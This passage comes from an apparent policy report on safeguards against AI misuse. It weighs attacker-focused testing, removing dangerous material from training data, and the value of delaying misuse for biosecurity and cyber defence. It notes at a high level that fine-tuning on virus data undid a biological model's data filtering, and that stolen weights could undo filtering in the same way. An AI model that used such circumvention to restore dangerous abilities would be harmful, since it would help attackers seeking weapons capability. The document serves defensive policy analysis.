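The test was the right one because it measured what a capable attacker could make the model do instead of whether the original model refused. The two comparisons are less convincing. Doing worse than o3 was less reassuring than OpenAI's rating suggested, because two days later the company treated gpt-5-thinking, a model about as capable in biology, as High. Comparing a model with existing open models can also miss how small steps add up, a concern OpenAI had about ChatGPT agent.

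A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model doesn't learn it. Bengio and colleagues consider this more robust than unlearning for open-weight models. Filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. But training datasets are so large that some harmful material probably remains, and filtering can also remove useful abilities. It is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because the code a model learns to program from also helps it learn to attack.

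Data filtering can also be undone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a biological AI model whose developers had left sensitive data out of its training. Researchers got around this by fine-tuning the model on data from 110 viruses that infect humans. Anthropic removed some material from Claude's training data, and thinks it plausible that a sophisticated thief with the weights could undo the removal in the same way. An attacker would need the missing data and the skill to use it, which excludes many of the novices whom the biological thresholds mostly concern.

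In the simple model, filtering makes the substitute less useful to attackers without making it less available. Suppose half the attackers can switch, but the open model gives them only half as much help as the closed one would without safeguards. The reduction in harm then rises from 44% to 69%. This is a large gain from an imperfect measure, but it depends on the developers of open models, who compete partly on how capable those models are.

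### What a delay is worth

The main argument for safeguards that only delay misuse is that defenders can use AISI's "adaptation buffer" to prepare. In the formula used by Clymer and colleagues, a safeguard makes an attack take longer, while preparation would lower the chance that it succeeds or the damage it does. The benefits of preparation remain after the safeguard has stopped mattering, and they apply whichever model the attacker uses.

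Delaying a large risk has some value even if nobody uses the delay to prevent it. On Righetti's central estimate, four months without the additional risk would avoid about 4,000 expected deaths, or about 3,500 if the safeguard were 88% effective. These figures apply only to an AI as capable as the one he imagined, and the mid-2025 models in the Active Site trial did not raise the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks.

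The objection is that four months may be less time than a government needs to notice the ability, let alone pass a law and enforce it. Companies can lengthen the period by telling governments what a model can do before releasing it, but a developer of open models can shorten it without warning. Each new generation of closed models brings a new delay, but defenders then have to prepare for the next ability before they have finished preparing for the last.

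The time is most useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models as attackers. Defenders who get a capable model first can find and repair flaws before anyone can exploit them with an open one. Anthropic thinks robust defences against biological and chemical weapons are much harder to build, so a few months would achieve less there. Screening DNA orders is a partial exception. Some suppliers already do it, so governments could extend it to the others without waiting for new technology.
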